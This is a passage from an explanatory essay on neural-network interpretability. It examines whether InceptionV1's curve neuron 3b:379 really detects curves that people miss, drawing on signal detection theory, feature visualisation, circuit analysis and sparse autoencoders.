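# When a neural unit detects something people miss: telling superhuman feature detection from spurious correlation

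## What it means for a unit to detect something, and how units are examined

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories, such as tiger shark, school bus or monarch butterfly. For more than a decade, most classifiers have been neural networks, whose rules nobody writes by hand. Engineers show the network many labelled photographs and adjust millions of internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. Training determines which visual properties the network relies on, and no list of them exists. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of these networks, try to make one by working out what each component responds to.

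People can usually check what a unit detects by looking at the pictures that activate it most. If it responds to wheels, those pictures have wheels in them. But a unit that seems to detect some property can also respond to pictures where people don't see that property, as happened with a curve-detecting neuron in the classifier InceptionV1. People may have missed something real, or the unit may have been responding to something else. Looking at the pictures can't settle which, because it's unclear whether people can reliably see the property.

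### From pixels to activations

A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) examines AlexNet, a 2012 network that takes in a grid of 224 by 224 pixels. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, small templates of 11 by 11 pixels, and the network slides each one across the image in steps of four pixels. At each stop, it multiplies the pixel values under the template by the template's weights and adds up the products. Bright pixels raise the sum where the weight is positive and lower it where the weight is negative. If the sum is below zero, the network replaces it with zero, a step called ReLU. The resulting number is called an activation.

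The next layer does the same with the first layer's activations in place of pixels. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues explain in *Zoom In* (2020) that every neuron in InceptionV1 is a weighted sum of neurons in the layer before, followed by the cut-off at zero. AlexNet has five of these sliding-filter layers. Occasional pooling steps between layers keep only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. Two layers of 4,096 neurons each then combine activations from all over the image, and a last layer has 1,000 neurons, one per category. Softmax, a formula, turns those 1,000 scores into probabilities.

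A *unit* is any single number that the network computes. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, define it broadly, as any scalar function of the network's input, which is useful because there are several kinds of unit. One filter at one position in the image is a neuron. The same filter across all positions is a channel, though plenty of papers say "neuron" for both. An output score is also a unit, but the choice of score matters. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) point out in *Feature Visualization* that the probability for a class can rise simply because the alternatives have become less likely, while the raw score before softmax tracks the evidence for that class alone.

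A unit can also be a direction in activation space, which is a weighted mixture of many neurons. To learn the weights, researchers often show the network images with and without some property, record the activations, and fit the mixture that best separates the two groups. One reason to study directions is that single neurons can be *polysemantic*, responding to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, with no subtle property common to all three.

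A *feature*, by contrast, is a visual property of images, such as a curve or a furry texture. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) treats "unit" and "feature" as synonyms, but the distinction matters when the dispute is over whether a unit and a feature match. A unit is a *detector* of a feature if its activation depends on that feature, and not merely on the feature's *correlates*, the things that tend to accompany it.

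### Two questions inside the word "spurious"

Suppose a unit responds strongly to a picture of a bird on a branch. As Nguyen and colleagues observe, the picture leaves it unclear whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. Finding out requires pictures that show one without the other, such as birds in flight and bare branches. If the unit turns out to respond to branches, its apparent response to birds was spurious, meaning that it was really a response to something correlated with birds.

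People also use the word for a different failure. Photographers tend to find cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier trained on their photographs may label a cow on sand as a camel. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) opens with this example. A unit inside that classifier might detect grass perfectly. The mistake would be inferring "cow" from grass, which works only because of where people happen to photograph cattle. Grass is a *spurious feature*, meaning that it is present in the image but predicts the label only because of how someone collected or composed the data.

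Whether a unit detects a feature is a separate question from whether that feature bears on the label. The grass unit detects grass, which has no proper bearing on "cow". Horns do bear on the label, but a unit that researchers have catalogued as a horn detector might respond to bare twigs behind the herd instead of horns. A claim of superhuman detection concerns only whether the unit detects the feature. A network could in principle detect a feature far better than people do, even if that feature is not a proper basis for the label.

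The literature rarely distinguishes the two. Bell and Wang examined how 287 machine-learning papers used the word "spurious". *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) gives the definition from statistics, a relationship that is coincidental or confounded by an outside variable. That definition is about causes, but only 12 of the 287 papers relied on causation. Many more called a correlation spurious because it failed to hold on new data (126), was irrelevant to the task (104), or wasn't something a person would have used (53). The last standard is unsuitable here because it makes any ability that people lack spurious by definition. Bell and Wang similarly object that in many fields, including medical diagnosis, the aim is to surpass human performance.

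### When the unit responds and the person sees nothing

A unit produces a number and a person produces a yes or a no, so comparing them requires a threshold above which the unit's activation counts as a yes. The names for the results come from signal detection theory, which radar researchers developed in the early 1950s and psychologists soon adopted. A yes is a *hit* if the feature is present and a *false alarm* if it is absent. A no is a *miss* if the feature is present and a *correct rejection* if it is absent. When a unit and a person judge the same image, there are four possible combinations of answers, and each can be read in two ways, depending on whether the feature is present.

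| Unit | Person | If the feature is present | If the feature is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | two hits | two false alarms |
| yes | no | unit hits, person misses | unit gives a false alarm, person correctly rejects |
| no | yes | unit misses, person hits | unit correctly rejects, person gives a false alarm |
| no | no | two misses | two correct rejections |

Every claim of superhuman detection concerns cases in the "unit yes, person no" row, but we can't tell from the two answers which column a case belongs in. Treating the person's labels as the truth puts every case in that row into the right-hand column. It also automatically gives the person a perfect score, with no misses and no false alarms, so the unit can at best match that score, however good it is.

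Comparing a unit with people requires *ground truth*, meaning knowledge of whether the feature is present that depends on neither the unit nor what those people see. Examples are a drawing program's record of where it put a curve and a laboratory test on the patient in a medical photograph.

It also needs a *human baseline*, which is the measured performance of people answering the same question about the same images. One labeller's impressions during a long session make a poor baseline, because people who watch for rare targets report fewer of them as time goes on. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes a task in which this decline begins within three minutes. The paper adds that a falling detection rate doesn't show that people have become worse at telling targets from non-targets, since they may only have become more reluctant to say yes.

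### Ways of examining a unit

The easiest method is to run a large image collection through the network and look at the pictures, or patches of pictures, that activate the unit most. These *dataset examples* show how the unit behaves on real photographs, but they can't show whether it responds to a bird or to the branch the bird sits on, and the top-ranked images can make a unit look much more selective than it is. Gale and colleagues describe an AlexNet neuron for which 59 of the 60 most activating images showed monarch butterflies. It counts as a butterfly detector by an earlier research group's standard, which requires three quarters of the top 60. Yet those 59 were only 5 per cent of the 1,241 monarch images in the set, and 72 other monarch images gave an activation of exactly zero. When the researchers lowered the threshold to the value that best separated monarchs from the rest, more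 than 99 per cent of the images above it showed something else. This is partly because monarchs are rare in the set, at about one image in 580, so even a modest rate of false alarms over some 720,000 other images produces far more false alarms than hits.

Oikarinen and colleagues give a smaller example of the same problem. A unit responds to dogs and cats and nothing else. All its top images contain a pet, and therefore an animal, so the description "animal detector" fits them all. The error becomes apparent only when the unit doesn't respond to photographs of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

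*Feature visualisation* does away with the photographs and builds an image from scratch. It begins with random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's activation, nudges all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats. *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 rounds per picture. Training a network involves much the same calculation, except that training changes the weights and leaves the images alone. Left to itself the procedure tends to end in high-frequency static that excites the unit strongly and looks like nothing, so researchers subtract a penalty for unnatural images. In the notation of Nguyen and colleagues, the result is

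$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,\big(a(x) - R(x)\big)$$

where $a(x)$ is the unit's activation for image $x$ and $R(x)$ is the penalty, or regularisation term. $R$ might, for instance, add up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so that static costs a lot and smooth shapes cost little. Another common trick is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each round, which favours patterns that survive small movements.

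The method can separate the bird from the branch, since nothing in the procedure favors drawing a branch if branches don't affect the unit's activation. But a strong penalty, such as a second network trained to produce realistic photographs, makes the images look better and may add the branch back because real birds sit on branches. A single image may also show only one of the things the unit responds to, and researchers disagree about how far to rely on such images as evidence.

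*Attribution* means working out what in a particular image produced the unit's activation. This is simple when tracing back only one layer. The unit's value before the cut-off at zero is a weighted sum, so each earlier unit's contribution is exactly its activation times its weight. If three earlier units have activations of 3, 2 and 0, and the weights are +2, −1 and +4, the contributions are 6, −2 and 0, which add up to 4 (setting aside any constant that the unit adds to every sum). Tracing the activation back to the pixels is harder, because the cut-offs and pooling steps in between mean there is no single correct way to calculate each pixel's contribution. Different methods calculate it differently and show the result as a heatmap over the photograph. A heatmap shows where in the image the activation came from, but not what the unit responded to there. Heat on the bird's wing could be due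 to its outline, its colour or the texture of its feathers.

Researchers generate their own images to vary one property at a time. A *synthetic stimulus* might be a single black arc on a grey background, which a program redraws at every angle while keeping the thickness, length and colour the same. Plotting the unit's activation against the angle gives a *tuning curve*. The method comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel recorded from a cell in a cat's visual cortex and found that it fired for a bar of light at certain orientations and positions. The ground truth for a synthetic stimulus is known because the program sets its properties. But an arc on plain grey is much simpler than a photograph, and a unit that responds correctly to drawings may not do so in cluttered scenes.

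*Ablation* means switching a unit off, usually by fixing its activation at zero, and seeing what the network gets wrong without it. In one such experiment, which Gale and colleagues discuss, removing the units most selective for a category tended to hurt recognition of that category more than others. They still decline to call the units object detectors, which is reasonable because ablation only shows what the network uses a unit for. If a classifier relies on grass to recognise cows, switching off its grass unit will make it worse at recognising cows, even though the unit detects grass.

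### Two scores

Counting hits alone rewards anyone who says yes all the time. The sensitivity index, written $d'$ and pronounced "d-prime", corrects for this:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of feature-present images that get a yes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of feature-absent images that do. The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A $d'$ of 0 means performance is no better than guessing.

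Anderson (2015), in *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience*, describes an invented experiment in which a spiritualist and a sceptic each listen to 100 clips of radio noise, 50 of which contain a faint voice. The spiritualist reports a voice in 92 per cent of the clips that have one and in 48 per cent of those that don't. The sceptic's figures are 58 and 9 per cent. The value of $d'$, which measures how well a listener tells voice from noise, is 1.41 − (−0.05) = 1.46 for the spiritualist and 0.20 − (−1.34) = 1.54 for the sceptic. The spiritualist detected 17 more of the real voices because of a greater willingness to say yes, and was, if anything, slightly worse at telling voice from noise. Similarly, finding many genuine curves that a unit caught and a person missed would prove very little until someone had also counted the false alarms.

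A unit's hit and false-alarm rates depend on the threshold the researcher sets. The *ROC curve* (for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from radar) plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from the highest activation to the lowest. The area under that curve, the AUC, is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. It equals the chance that a random image with the feature activates the unit more than a random image without it. Suppose three patches with a curve give activations of 9, 6 and 2, and three without give 5, 1 and 0. The patch with a curve has the higher activation in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 2 and 5, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

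Researchers already apply AUC to single units. INVERT, a method that *CoSy* (2024) describes, labels a unit with the concept, or combination of concepts, whose presence or absence the unit best distinguishes. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) reports AUC alongside average activation, because a unit with high average activation on one concept may also fire strongly on many other things.

AUC is insensitive to missing labels when the feature is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images have the feature, and a unit ranks those 100 above all the others, giving it an AUC of 1. If half of the 100 correct labels are removed at random, the description of the unit becomes badly incomplete, but the AUC drops only to about 0.997 because the 50 mislabelled images are far outnumbered by the 9,900 true negatives. Oikarinen and colleagues ran tests of this kind on 18 scores and concluded that AUC shouldn't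 be used alone as evidence for a description. The problem is probably less serious when a unit and a group of people are tested on the same images against the same ground truth, because an error in the labels then affects both.

A person who answers only yes or no has no adjustable threshold, so their answers give a single point on the ROC plot. For Anderson's sceptic, that point would be a false-alarm rate of 0.09 and a hit rate of 0.58. Comparing a unit with the sceptic means setting the unit's threshold so that its false-alarm rate is also 0.09, then measuring its hit rate. *Superhuman detection* means that the unit discriminates the feature better than the human baseline does, scored against ground truth. A hit rate reliably above 0.58 would be evidence of it here.

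## The curve neuron in InceptionV1: evidence that it responds to curves

InceptionV1, a network from 2014, learned its categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Its training did not reward it for finding curves, but ten neurons in one of its early layers, mixed3b (3b for short), appear to detect them, each at a different orientation. Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published a study of these neurons in 2020. Several of their experiments concern a single neuron, 3b:379, named for its layer and number. "Neuron" here means a whole channel, and its activation for a patch of a photograph is the channel's value at one position.

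Most researchers accepted that the first layer of a vision network contains edge detectors, but many doubted that later layers contain detectors of ears or cars. The team therefore chose curves, which are only modestly more complex than edges. Curves are also easy to draw by computer, and layer 3b is close enough to the pixels that the team could follow every connection back to the input.

"This neuron detects curves" can mean several things, and the team separated four of them.

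| Claim | What it means | Experiments meant to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | The neuron responds to the curve itself, and not to something that accompanies curves | Feature visualisation; attribution |
| Generality | It responds to many kinds of curve, over a wide range of radii and whatever their colour, brightness or texture | Drawn curves |
| Purity | It isn't polysemantic and has no second function of any importance | Photographs from every level of activation, with attribution; later, the weights |
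| Family | The ten neurons together cover all orientations | Rotated photographs; drawn curves |

The claim that the neuron detects curves people overlook depends mainly on causality and purity. If 3b:379 responds to something that tends to occur with curves, or has a second function, it can fire at a patch that contains no curve, visible or hidden.

### Synthesised images and photographs

Every time Olah and colleagues ran feature visualisation on the curve neurons, it produced curves. To find anything else the neurons might respond to, they added a diversity term, which favours batches of images that differ from each other, but the images still contained only curves. When the same method is applied to the network's polysemantic cat-and-car neuron, it produces parts of both cats and cars. Olah and colleagues argue that feature visualisation establishes a causal link, since everything in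 the image is there because it raised the neuron's activation.

That argument covers only the neuron's strongest responses. A neuron could respond most strongly to curves and weakly to something quite different, and an optimiser that maximises the neuron's activation would be unlikely to produce the weaker stimulus. Cammarata's team raised this possibility and then looked at photographs.

Before the cut-off at zero, 3b:379 has an average value of about −200 across the dataset. It gets above zero in only about 11 per cent of cases, and above zero the frequency falls off exponentially, so weak responses are far more common than strong ones. The team sampled patches at random from every part of this range, including the negative part:

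- The strongest activations came from curves much like the one in the feature visualisation.
- Weak positive activations came from imperfect curves, which were too flat, tilted away from the preferred orientation or otherwise defective.
- Values near zero came mostly from straight lines and patches without arcs, along with some curves about 45 degrees off.
- The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees off.

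This is better evidence than a page of top-ranked images, which proved so misleading for AlexNet's monarch neuron. For 3b:379 the pictures change in an orderly way from one end of the range to the other. (One member of the team also labelled patches by hand, and the "superhuman" remark comes from that exercise.)

The photographs don't rule out that 3b:379 responds to something correlated with curves. Many of the patches that activate it most are parts of clocks, so it could be a clock detector. To check, the team used attribution to calculate how much each neuron in the layer below, 3a, had contributed to the activation. They took absolute values so that inhibiting neurons would show up too, and used feature visualisation to draw an image that activates the contributing neurons in those proportions. The drawings traced the curves in the patches, which suggests that the rim of a clock is what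 activates the neuron. This is a good check on the clock idea, but the drawings depend on what the neurons in 3a respond to, so part of the question remains open for that layer.

To test the family claim, the researchers took photographs that activated one of the ten neurons, rotated them, and recorded all ten. Each neuron's activation formed a bell shape around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron stopped firing, the next one started. This is also indirect evidence that the neurons don't respond to clocks as such, since a neuron that did ought to keep firing when a piece of clock rim is given a quarter turn. But rotation can't separate a curve from whatever is attached to it, because the marks on the clock face turn with the rim.

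### Drawn curves and angles

The team wrote a program that draws single curves, varied their orientation and radius, and plotted the activation for each combination on a heatmap. Some drawings activated the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. The strongest responses came from arcs with about the same orientation and curvature as the feature visualisation. The team presents the drawings mainly as support for generality, but they may also be the best evidence for causality, because each image contains very little besides the curve, with no object such as a clock that could explain the response.

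The heatmap was triangular because tightly bent arcs activate a given neuron over a wider range of rotations than shallow arcs do. The tighter an arc is bent, the closer it comes to a full circle, which contains a curve at every orientation, and the further it gets from a straight line, which contains none. The team also changed the colour of the curves and tried filled shapes as well as outlines. The results supported what the photographs had suggested, that these changes have little effect on the neurons' responses.

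The curve neurons respond to curves with such a wide range of radii that they even respond partially to straight edges within a narrow band of orientations, and a straight edge is a curve with an infinite radius. So perhaps the neurons respond to any shape with the right orientation, and curves just happen to be common examples. The researchers couldn't draw every possible shape, so they chose one alternative to test, angles formed by two straight lines meeting at a point.

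Angles did activate the neurons. On the heatmap, the responses formed two narrow lines, one for each arm of the angle, where that arm lined up with a tangent of the preferred curve. Responses peaked where the lines touched, at the angle most like the preferred curve. Rounding off the corner in stages raised the peak each time and gradually filled in the two lines to form the triangle seen for arcs. This is expected of a unit whose activation rises as a shape gets closer to a particular curve. It also means a weak activation alone doesn't distinguish a faint or flattened curve from a corner.

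Tiny changes to a drawn curve could change the neuron's activation dramatically, which gave the triangles on the heatmaps wispy edges and makes a clear verdict harder. Two drawings that a person can barely tell apart might differ by several standard deviations in activation. If a researcher's threshold falls between the two values, the neuron counts as detecting the curve in one drawing and missing it in the other, even though both contain the same curve. The team saw the same problem in neurons as early as the network's second layer, so it isn't limited to curves.

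The neurons also respond to short lines perpendicular to the curve, on either side of it, like the teeth of a comb. The team called this *combing*. They found it in curve detectors from many models, including models trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes, and they mention weak evidence of something similar in the visual cortex of a macaque. They offer several explanations without choosing one. The network may have learned that curves often come with perpendicular lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around the rim of a clock. Combing may let the same neurons help detect fur, or the lines may just provide contrast with the curve. Or combing may have no use and be only a by-product of a convenient way to wire a curve detector.

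If the explanation is spokes and clock marks, then the neuron responds partly to a correlate of curves, and curves are only part of what causes it to activate. Under any of these explanations, some of the activation can come from marks that aren't the curve, so a very faint arc with spokes might exceed a threshold that the same arc without spokes would not.

Drawn stimuli can mislead too. Unit 4a:406, in the next layer, looks like a detector of upward-facing curves, apart from some confusing responses at two other angles. A researcher who had tested it only on drawn arcs would probably have called it a slightly odd curve detector. Photographs explain the confusing responses, because they show that the unit responds to the tops of cups and pans viewed at a slant. The researchers decided it was better to think of the unit as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. They acknowledged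 that this was a judgement call, since layer 4a is where the network moves from abstract shapes to objects.

Olah and colleagues conclude that curves cause the 3b neurons to fire, and that any other stimuli that do so are rare or have weaker effects. That conclusion is reasonable for a general account of what these neurons do. It gives less support to the claim that they detect curves people miss, because patches where a neuron fires and a person sees no curve are where one would expect to find those other stimuli.

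### Reading the algorithm from the weights

Except for the attribution step, all of these experiments study the neuron without examining how the network computes its response. A follow-up paper, *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), worked out that computation from the weights of the connections that lead from the pixels to the ten neurons. The earliest layers contain Gabor filters, small striped templates that respond to edges at one orientation. These feed units that detect rough lines, which feed units that detect clean lines and small, early curves. The neurons in 3b combine the lines and early curves.

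An early curve detector in 3a connects to a neuron in 3b through a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each relative position. Olah and colleagues found that when both prefer the same orientation, the positive weights form the shape of the curve, with small or negative weights around them. The 3b neuron therefore adds up evidence from small pieces of curve that lie along an arc and follow its direction at each point. An early detector for the opposite orientation has negative weights along the arc, so a curve that faces the wrong way lowers the total. This fits the results from the photographs, where misoriented curves gave the most negative values.

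The same arrangement recurs across the family of curve detectors. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, compared four curve detectors at right angles to one another and found that the pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation. They chose these four because their weights are unusually clean. Still, the rotation strongly suggests that the network repeats one procedure, so anyone who understands one of the neurons already understands most of how the others work.

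Chris Olah, one of the researchers on both studies, then tested the account by building a curve detector from scratch. He set about 50,000 weights by hand, using his understanding of how the network detects curves and without copying its values. The team showed drawn curves of various radii and orientations to both sets of neurons. The hand-built neurons' responses came close to those of the network's own, but they were less tolerant of different colours and textures.

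Examining the weights adds to the evidence from the strong responses to drawn curves, because response experiments can cover only the images somebody has tried. Two units might respond identically to every drawing and every sampled photograph, yet respond differently to the next image. The weights determine the response to every possible image. Someone who understands them should be able to predict the effect of changing one, which is why Olah and colleagues describe claims about circuits as falsifiable.

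In the philosophy of science, *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) draws a similar distinction between methods that correlate a system's inputs with its outputs and explanations that identify the mechanism in between. Explaining a mechanism means taking the system apart, working out what each part does and showing how the parts together produce the behaviour. Sometimes researchers also build a working model from what they've learned, which Rabiza calls recomposition. The hand-built curve detector is an example. If the team had been badly wrong about what the parts do or how they fit together, a network built to their description probably wouldn't have responded to curves in the same way.

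The rebuilt network shows that the procedure is enough to produce roughly the right responses to drawn curves, but not that the original does nothing else. Olah and colleagues found no sign in the weights of a second cause of firing, but they also mention many smaller weights whose role they don't understand. Although those weights could hardly account for a response of 24 standard deviations, they might well account for the weak responses to cluttered patches that are in dispute. The test also used clean drawings, in which people would easily see the curves too.

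### One neuron or a shared representation

So far the unit has been a single neuron, mostly because the network is built from neurons. The curve family gives some reason to doubt that choice. The ten neurons' preferred orientations, plotted around a circle, leave two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Cammarata's team attributed this partly to "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different orientations and help to fill the gaps.

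Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for curve detectors among mixtures of neurons instead, with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a small second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few ingredients:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

$x$ is the list of activations at one position in an image, and $b$ is a constant. Each $d_i$ is a direction in activation space, and $f_i(x)$ is the amount of that direction in $x$. Training pushes the sum to match $x$, while a penalty keeps most of the $f_i(x)$ at zero. For layer 3b, Gorton allowed eight times as many directions as there were neurons. The autoencoder receives no labels, so if a direction responds to curves, it's because curves help to summarise the activations. Researchers usually call the directions "features", but they are units, and each needs testing like any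 other.

Gorton tested the autoencoder's directions on the same kind of drawn curves that Cammarata's team had used. Some directions closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at in-between orientations that no neuron responded to. The autoencoder also split a double-curve neuron, 3b:359, mainly into two directions that each responded to one curve, plus a leftover direction that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the leftover was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties. As the penalty rose, the leftover's maximum activation shrank and the two single-curve directions grew, which supports the suspicion.

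Gorton calls this "a very early report" and doesn't try to show systematically that the examples are typical. To save computing time, the main experiments used only the 5-by-5 branch of 3b, where curve detectors are concentrated. Further work showed that directions often spread across branches, and even the most concentrated one had only about 80 per cent of its positive weight in the 5-by-5 branch. The autoencoder therefore probably missed some curve-related structure.

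One could keep adding directions indefinitely to fill more gaps. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026) argues that the neurons and the autoencoder's directions both break up a single object. Orientation varies continuously, so the activations for curves at all orientations should form a continuous loop, or *manifold*. An autoencoder that has to use single directions can only cover the loop in pieces.

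Their alternative, a *block-sparse featurizer*, groups the directions into blocks that switch on or off together:

$$x \approx \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g$$

$S$ is the small set of active blocks, $D_g$ holds the directions in block $g$, and $z_g$ is a short list of numbers giving the position within the block. The length of $z_g$ measures how strongly the property is present, and its direction gives the variety, which for curves is the orientation. A single block stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation and reproduced the whole loop.

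The researchers gave the block 16 dimensions, although a plain circle needs only two, and then examined how it used the extra room. They rotated a drawn curve through a full turn and recorded the block's contribution $m(\theta)$ at each angle $\theta$. Anything that repeats after a full turn can be written as a sum of waves, known as Fourier modes. Leaving out a constant,

$$m(\theta) = \sum_{\omega \geq 1} \big(a_\omega \cos \omega\theta + b_\omega \sin \omega\theta\big)$$

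where $\omega$ counts how many times the wave repeats per turn, and $a_\omega$ and $b_\omega$ are fixed lists of numbers. The first mode carried 59 per cent of the variance, the second 18 and the third 12. The first distinguishes every orientation from every other. The second repeats every 180 degrees, so it has the same value for a curve and for that curve turned upside down, and the third repeats every 120 degrees.

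The higher modes help explain how narrowly tuned neurons can draw on one loop. With the first mode alone, a neuron's response would be a broad cosine, still at half its peak 60 degrees from the preferred orientation. With the second and third modes added in equal amounts, the response drops to half within 30 degrees, because the waves all peak together at the preferred orientation and partly cancel elsewhere. On this view, each curve neuron is a different mixture of the same few waves.

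Fourier analysis can break any repeating signal into waves, so the extra modes could have come from noise or from the featurizer. To check, Fel and colleagues kept the first mode of the real input, replaced everything else with random noise of the same total energy, and put the result through the same block. The second and third modes then had about 0.04 per cent of the variance each, against 18.3 and 12.0 for the real curves. In the network's raw response, before the block processed it, the two modes had even larger shares, about 26 and 17 per cent. So the waves do come from the network. The check doesn't show that later layers use the loop as a single object, and a method designed to find low-dimensional blocks tends to produce that kind of description.

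The finding that 3b:379 responds to curves still holds, but a low activation doesn't necessarily mean that no curve is present. The curve may just be at the wrong angle for this neuron, while other neurons respond strongly. "This neuron detects curves" is therefore shorthand for saying that it responds to curves near one orientation and is part of a representation that covers all orientations.

The choice of unit also determines what people should be asked in a comparison. The length of $z_g$ is a single number, so it counts as a unit too, and for it people should be asked whether a patch contains a curve at any orientation. For 3b:379, they should be asked only about curves close to its preferred orientation. If they were asked about any curve, the comparison would count a miss every time the neuron correctly did not respond to a curve facing the other way.

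## Images where the curve neuron fired and the labeller saw no curve

Nick Cammarata, the first author of the curve study, put this narrower question to himself for more than 800 patches of photographs. He labelled them without seeing how strongly each one had activated 3b:379. To choose the patches, the team divided the neuron's activations into bins of 100 and drew a fixed number at random from each bin, so the rare strong responses got as much attention as the common weak ones. Cammarata used four labels:

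- *Curve*: the patch has a curve at about the orientation shown in the neuron's feature visualisation, and it runs across most of the patch.
- *Imperfect curve*: the patch has a similar curve with a significant defect. It might be too flat, slightly off in orientation, or interrupted by an angle.
- *Opposing curve*: the patch has a curve more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.
- *Unrelated*: the patch has no curve.

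These definitions don't mention faintness. A barely visible arc across the whole patch meets the definition of "curve", but a labeller who doesn't notice it will put it under "unrelated".

When the team plotted the labels against activation, the groups separated cleanly. But many patches activated the neuron even though Cammarata had labelled them neither curve nor imperfect curve. The patches come from ordinary photographs, so there is no ground truth for whether they contain curves.

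### Weighting the labels by how strongly the neuron fires

Drawing equally from every bin shows what the patches at each level of activation contain, but it hides how common each level is. The team therefore reweighted the results by how often each activation occurs across ImageNet. Strong responses were too rare to see on the resulting plot. Only a small fraction of the patches with a weak response or none were curves, but there are so many of these patches that they included most of the patches labelled as curves. The team attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of curves.

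This is also why they published no precision-recall curve, the usual summary of a detector's performance on a rare target. Precision is the share of the detector's positive results that are correct, and recall is another name for the hit rate. To take invented figures, suppose the neuron fires strongly for one patch in 1,000, and nine in ten of those patches contain a curve. Suppose the labeller also marks 1 per cent of the other 999 patches as curves. Every 1,000 patches would then contain about ten apparent misses and an average of 0.9 hits, so recall would come out at about 8 per cent. If the labeller were wrong about all ten, the true recall would be 100 per cent.

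Leaving the curve out was sensible. But labels that are too unreliable to measure the neuron's misses are no better at measuring the labeller's.

The team used a different summary, *contribution to expected value*. The expected value of the neuron is its average activation over all patches,

$$E[a] = \sum_a a \, p(a)$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of patches that give activation $a$. Each level contributes $a \, p(a)$ to the sum. If 100 patches out of 1,000 give an activation of 10 and two give an activation of 500, each group contributes the same amount, although one is fifty times larger. The measure roughly tracks how much a response influences the rest of the network, though the team thought it might understate the strong responses, because pooling favours them.

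By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of the neuron's output. The other 45 per cent comes from patches that Cammarata put in the other two groups. The team suggested that either he had mislabelled these patches or noise in the images had made the neuron misfire, but they didn't estimate how much of the 45 per cent came from each cause.

The superhuman claim depends on how much of the 45 per cent comes from overlooked curves and how much from misfires, and the 55 per cent figure doesn't settle this. If most of it comes from overlooked curves, the neuron responds almost only to curves and the labeller missed a lot, but if most of it comes from misfires, nearly half of the neuron's output has nothing to do with curves and the labeller was right to see none.

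### Afterimages and "subtle curves"

Cammarata's trouble with the task is one reason to suspect labelling errors. After hundreds of images of curves, he began to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a subtle curve was in the patch or an illusion.

In *Orientation tuning of curvature adaptation reveals both curvature-polarity-selective and non-selective mechanisms*, Bell, Gheorghiu and Kingdom (2009) studied the curvature after-effect, a change in how a contour looks to someone who has just been viewing another curved one. They found that the size of the effect depends on the orientation of the first contour. Someone who spends a long session looking for curves at one orientation may therefore be adapting to the curves they are trying to judge.

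An afterimage can make a labeller report a curve that isn't there. It can also lead a labeller who has learned to distrust faint curves to dismiss a real one. This second error would reflect a change in the labeller's willingness to say yes, a possibility that Skinner and Giesbrecht also raised about people who watch for rare targets.

The other reason to suspect labelling errors comes from attribution. For each patch that had activated the neuron without a curve label, the team made the same kind of picture they had used to check for clocks. They multiplied the activation of each 3a neuron by its weight, took the absolute value, and synthesised an image that activates the 3a neurons in the resulting proportions.

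In symbols, let $h(x)$ be the list of 3a activations for an image $x$, let $w$ be the weights, and let $x_0$ be the patch. Leaving out the penalty for unnatural images, the picture is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; v \cdot h(x), \qquad v = |\,w \odot h(x_0)\,|$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry.

Many of the pictures contained curves that Cammarata had not labelled. The team concluded, "In these cases, it seems 3b:379 is a superhuman curve detector."

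"It seems" marks the sentence as an impression, and "in these cases" limits it to patches where the picture contradicted the label. The study's main purpose was to persuade sceptics that curve detectors exist, which didn't require this claim.

Even so, the way the cases were picked favours the neuron. If two equally able observers sometimes disagree, and we look only at images where the first said yes, the second said no, and closer inspection revealed a curve, the first will always look better. A fair comparison would also count the patches where Cammarata saw a curve and the neuron responded weakly or did not respond. His labels include such cases too, but the team suspected that these were also at least partly due to labelling error, so it counted both kinds of disagreement, to some extent, against him.

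### Why the pictures might look curved anyway

The contributions are exact, so we know which 3a neurons drove the response. It is harder to show from this that the patch contains a curve.

Taking absolute values is one problem. In the earlier small example, three earlier units contributed 6, −2 and 0. Their absolute values are 6, 2 and 0, so the optimiser searches for a picture that activates the unit that lowered the response as well as the one that raised it. Early curve detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights, so a curve in the picture may represent something that counted against the response. Leaving out the negative contributions would fix this.

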